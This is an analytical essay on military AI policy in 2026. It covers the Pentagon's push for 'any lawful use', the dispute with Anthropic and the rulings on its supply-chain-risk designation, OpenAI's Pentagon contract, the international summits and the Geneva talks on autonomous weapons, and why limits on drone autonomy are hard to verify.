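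Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, promised to "match the velocity of America's AI industry", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. This promise ties the armed forces to a pace that competing companies set. If a developer cuts its safety testing from two months to two weeks to beat a competitor, soldiers may be using the less tested model a month after its release.

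Air defence shows why speed matters to commanders. If 40 drones will reach a warship in two minutes, an officer who needs ten seconds to check each target can approve only 12 shots, while a system that fires without approval and needs one second per target can deal with all 40. A navy that keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person approves each attack, may lose the ship. Jamming adds to the pressure, because an operator can't approve an attack by a drone that has lost its radio link. Both sides may prefer that people stay in charge, but neither wants to be the only one that requires human approval.

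Arbel and Tokson expect this fear to make commanders delegate too much to AI. They see an early example in the war in Ukraine, where both armies use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit permission.

But seconds matter in only some military decisions. A strike on a warehouse can wait ten minutes for a check, and in the cargo-ship incident only a second reading of the chatbot's report revealed the error. A rule could therefore require human approval for planned strikes while allowing automatic defence against incoming missiles. Hegseth's order doesn't require removing humans from decisions to fire, and a 2023 Pentagon directive still requires careful testing of autonomous weapons.

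Hegseth does not estimate either of the risks he compares. He also says that the United States already leads its adversaries, and in the 2016 race model a leader can take more precautions than a team in a close race. An army also needs aligned AI to win. It loses battles if its drones mistake its own trucks for the enemy's, and Payne's simulated crises suggest that an AI model can show restraint in one scenario and escalate in another.

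### Anthropic's limits and OpenAI's contract

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it held a $200 million Pentagon contract. In January the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to the radio station WFMD. Anthropic agreed to almost everything but refused two uses: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

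Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gives different reasons for objecting to the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance. He accepts that such weapons may one day be vital to national defence, but says today's models aren't reliable enough to control them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and says it didn't accept. His objection to mass surveillance is that the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

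Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have blocked little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time, and the argument was mainly about who would decide in future.

The talks collapsed on 27 February. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on the same day OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal of its own. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms:

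| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Wide military use with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent control of such weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No deliberate surveillance, even with purchased data |
| Technical controls | Restrictions built into Claude | OpenAI's own filters, cloud use only, staff with security clearance |

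OpenAI argues that its contract protects the same limits better than Anthropic's did, which is plausible for surveillance. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added the clause on purchased data, which covers the practice that worried Amodei. The deal also excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA.

The clause on weapons is weaker, because it forbids only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes can't loosen it. But in the passage OpenAI published, the clause on human control doesn't give a date for the laws and policies it refers to.

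OpenAI also says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out. This is true of a drone that has lost its link, but a connected drone could still receive its targets from a model in a data centre. Preventing that depends entirely on the contract's wording and OpenAI's filters. The Intercept (2026) objects that the public can't check whether any of these limits hold.

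### Two designations, two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon could have just ended the company's contract. Its chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Amodei says officials had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He pointed out that the two threats implied Claude was both dangerous and essential.

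Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts:

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
| April | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington | The judges refuse to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin sets aside the designation before her |
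| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The judges uphold the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the San Francisco case requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that openly enforcing a contract's terms did not meet that requirement. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She called the evidence behind the government's actions "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

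The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

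The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

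The majority's reading could affect other developers, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to find a risk to national security before excluding one. But 17 former national security officials told the court that no company could promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

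The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force for now. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

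### Whether a rival supplier defeated the limit

Whether a buyer can reject a supplier's limit depends on what else it can buy. Suppose an AI system is worth $500 million a year to the Pentagon, and a supplier's limit reduces this to $450 million. If nobody else sells such a system, the Pentagon does better to accept the limit than to go without. If a rival offers an equally good system with no limit and switching costs $30 million, the Pentagon gets $470 million by switching. If every supplier insists on the same limit, the Pentagon has no reason to switch. When only one supplier imposes a limit, the Pentagon therefore has reason to accept it only if switching would cost more than the value lost to the limit.

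Hegseth's order was meant to make switching easy by requiring AI systems built from parts that the Pentagon can replace "at commercial velocity". But replacing Claude was slow. The Pentagon used it to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) shows that the move was still unfinished in September, more than six months after the break.

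Officials were also more flexible when Anthropic had an unusual product to sell. In May, Michael described the company's Mythos model, which is especially good at finding weaknesses in software, as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. This fits the idea that suppliers have more bargaining power when buyers have no substitute.

The Pentagon would have found it harder to reject a limit shared by competing companies. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 100 Google employees asked their company to adopt limits like Anthropic's. But the Pentagon needs only one capable supplier to accept its terms, and an agreement among competitors to refuse them could look like an illegal boycott.

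While competing with Anthropic, OpenAI told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a risk and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. The Pentagon accepted surveillance limits from OpenAI similar to those it had refused from Anthropic, which suggests that it had reasons beyond price and quality for changing supplier.

Government power explains much of the pressure on Anthropic that competition does not. A customer with another willing supplier can let a contract lapse, but Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts the Pentagon's conduct with the ordinary ending of a contract. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that works for the Pentagon, and Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a "public example" of it. Even if Anthropic had been the only supplier, the government could have tried to force it to remove the limits.

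Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Claude, while government power made Anthropic's refusal far more damaging to the company. The demand came from Hegseth's order, and he didn't base it only on the race with foreign adversaries. The passage that requires "any lawful use" in AI contracts also attacks "utopian idealism", diversity programmes and "ideological 'tuning'" of models.

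Anthropic never gave in. It had withdrawn its pledge to pause two days before Amodei's statement, but it could have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing. Losing a $200 million contract was minor by comparison for a company that investors valued at almost $2 trillion in November, though the designation put more than the contract at risk.

### Who should set the limits

Trump said the United States would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights. The serious argument behind the insult is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and that a soldier shouldn't discover mid-battle that a supplier has set its model to refuse. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Under OpenAI's July principles, companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", according to Broadband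 Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

This argument is stronger against the limit on surveillance than against the one on weapons. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is like a manufacturer's warning that its engine will fail above a certain temperature, and a company can give such a warning without making defence policy. But how closely a democracy may watch its citizens is a political question, on which an AI company has no special authority.

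Still, "any lawful use" doesn't leave that question to voters either. It lets the executive do whatever Congress hasn't yet forbidden, including things Congress never considered because they were impossible before AI. And if a company declines to help, the government can buy from another.

Congress could settle both matters by law. Elected representatives would then set the rules, and the Pentagon couldn't avoid them by switching suppliers. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Such a law wouldn't bind Russia or China, though, and a commander who fears a faster enemy would want to know what limits those countries faced.

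### Three summits on responsible military AI

Governments have tried since 2023 to agree on principles at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The documents are voluntary:

| Summit | Document | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
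| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, gives the totals for the first two summits and doubts that there will be a fourth. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists the 45 states that have endorsed the latest document.

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* describes a declaration that asks little of states. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. States are to share information about how they oversee military AI only "where consistent with national security".

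Rivalry alone can't explain why the United States stopped signing. It already saw China as its main competitor in 2023 and 2024, when it restricted chip exports and endorsed the first two documents. By 2026 it had a different president, and a defense secretary who had just told his department to approach risk trade-offs as if it were at war. The military competition may also have intensified by then, but the change of government is the more obvious difference.

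The Spanish list of 2026 signatories includes some countries with dangerous neighbours, such as South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Russia, India and Israel did not sign. These signatures show that a country under threat can endorse principles on military AI, at least when nobody will enforce them.

China's reasons are harder to judge. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's representative promised openness and deeper practical cooperation at the same summit where China declined to sign. It also reports a Beijing newspaper's view that Washington refused for strategic reasons, but a Chinese state newspaper is not a reliable source on American motives.

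### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Once a person activates them, these weapons select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The convention already restricts mines and incendiary weapons and bans lasers designed to blind people.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the members' review conference in Geneva, a group of government experts had settled on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it would be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed immediate negotiations on binding rules, and that about 100 states supported such rules. The United States, Russia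 and Israel opposed the proposal.

The conference ended on 21 November, after a night of talks, with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

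The convention's rules made a stronger result unlikely because any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Even if each member independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to a text, the chance that all 128 would agree would be only 28%. A month before that result, 163 states had called for negotiations through a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia also slowed the work by objecting to the procedure, which forced the organisers to cancel several meetings.

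The 100 or so willing states could write their own treaty without the others, as other states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they were leaving it, citing the threat from Russia. This is unusually clear evidence that military rivalry can undo a standard, because these countries had kept the ban for years and gave it up when the threat grew.

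The United States opposed binding rules in Geneva the same week that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The two positions are compatible because each government can interpret an informal understanding as it likes. A treaty would raise the question of how to verify compliance.

### Counting missiles and checking software

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. The agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. Each country could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. Neither could see how many warheads a missile carried, so the agreement did not limit warheads.

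Rivals who distrust each other can therefore accept a limit on something that each can count for itself, though the limit may be imperfect. After 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both put more warheads on each missile. A thousand American silos could hold 1,000 warheads on single-warhead missiles, or up to 3,000 on the newer Minuteman III. Inspectors began to check the warheads on individual missiles only under later treaties.

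Satellites can't verify a limit on autonomy, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't. The difference may be a single software setting. To hide 70 missiles beyond a treaty limit of 700, a country would have to conceal factories, transport and bases, and its arsenal would be only 10% over the limit. But a country with 10,000 drones could remove human approval from all of them with an overnight update, a day after inspectors had left.

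Inspectors could ask for the software and the records of each attack, but sharing these would reveal how the drones find their targets and how to fool them. The records might also mislead, because an operator who approves a target every two seconds is formally in the loop but has no time to judge anything. Even after an attack, public information often doesn't show how far humans were involved, according to Anews.

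The temptation to cheat is also stronger with military AI than it was with nuclear missiles. By 1972 each superpower could already destroy the other, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. In the warship example, switching off human approval decides whether the ship survives.

Negotiators could still limit hardware, which inspectors can examine. They might cap the number of attack drones a country deploys, or ban drones that have no radio receiver and so can't obey an order to stop. A drone with a receiver could still ignore the order, just as a permitted missile silo could hold a missile with three warheads. But a country that kept to the cap would have fewer drones to switch to autonomous operation, and one that fitted receivers would at least be able to call off an attack.
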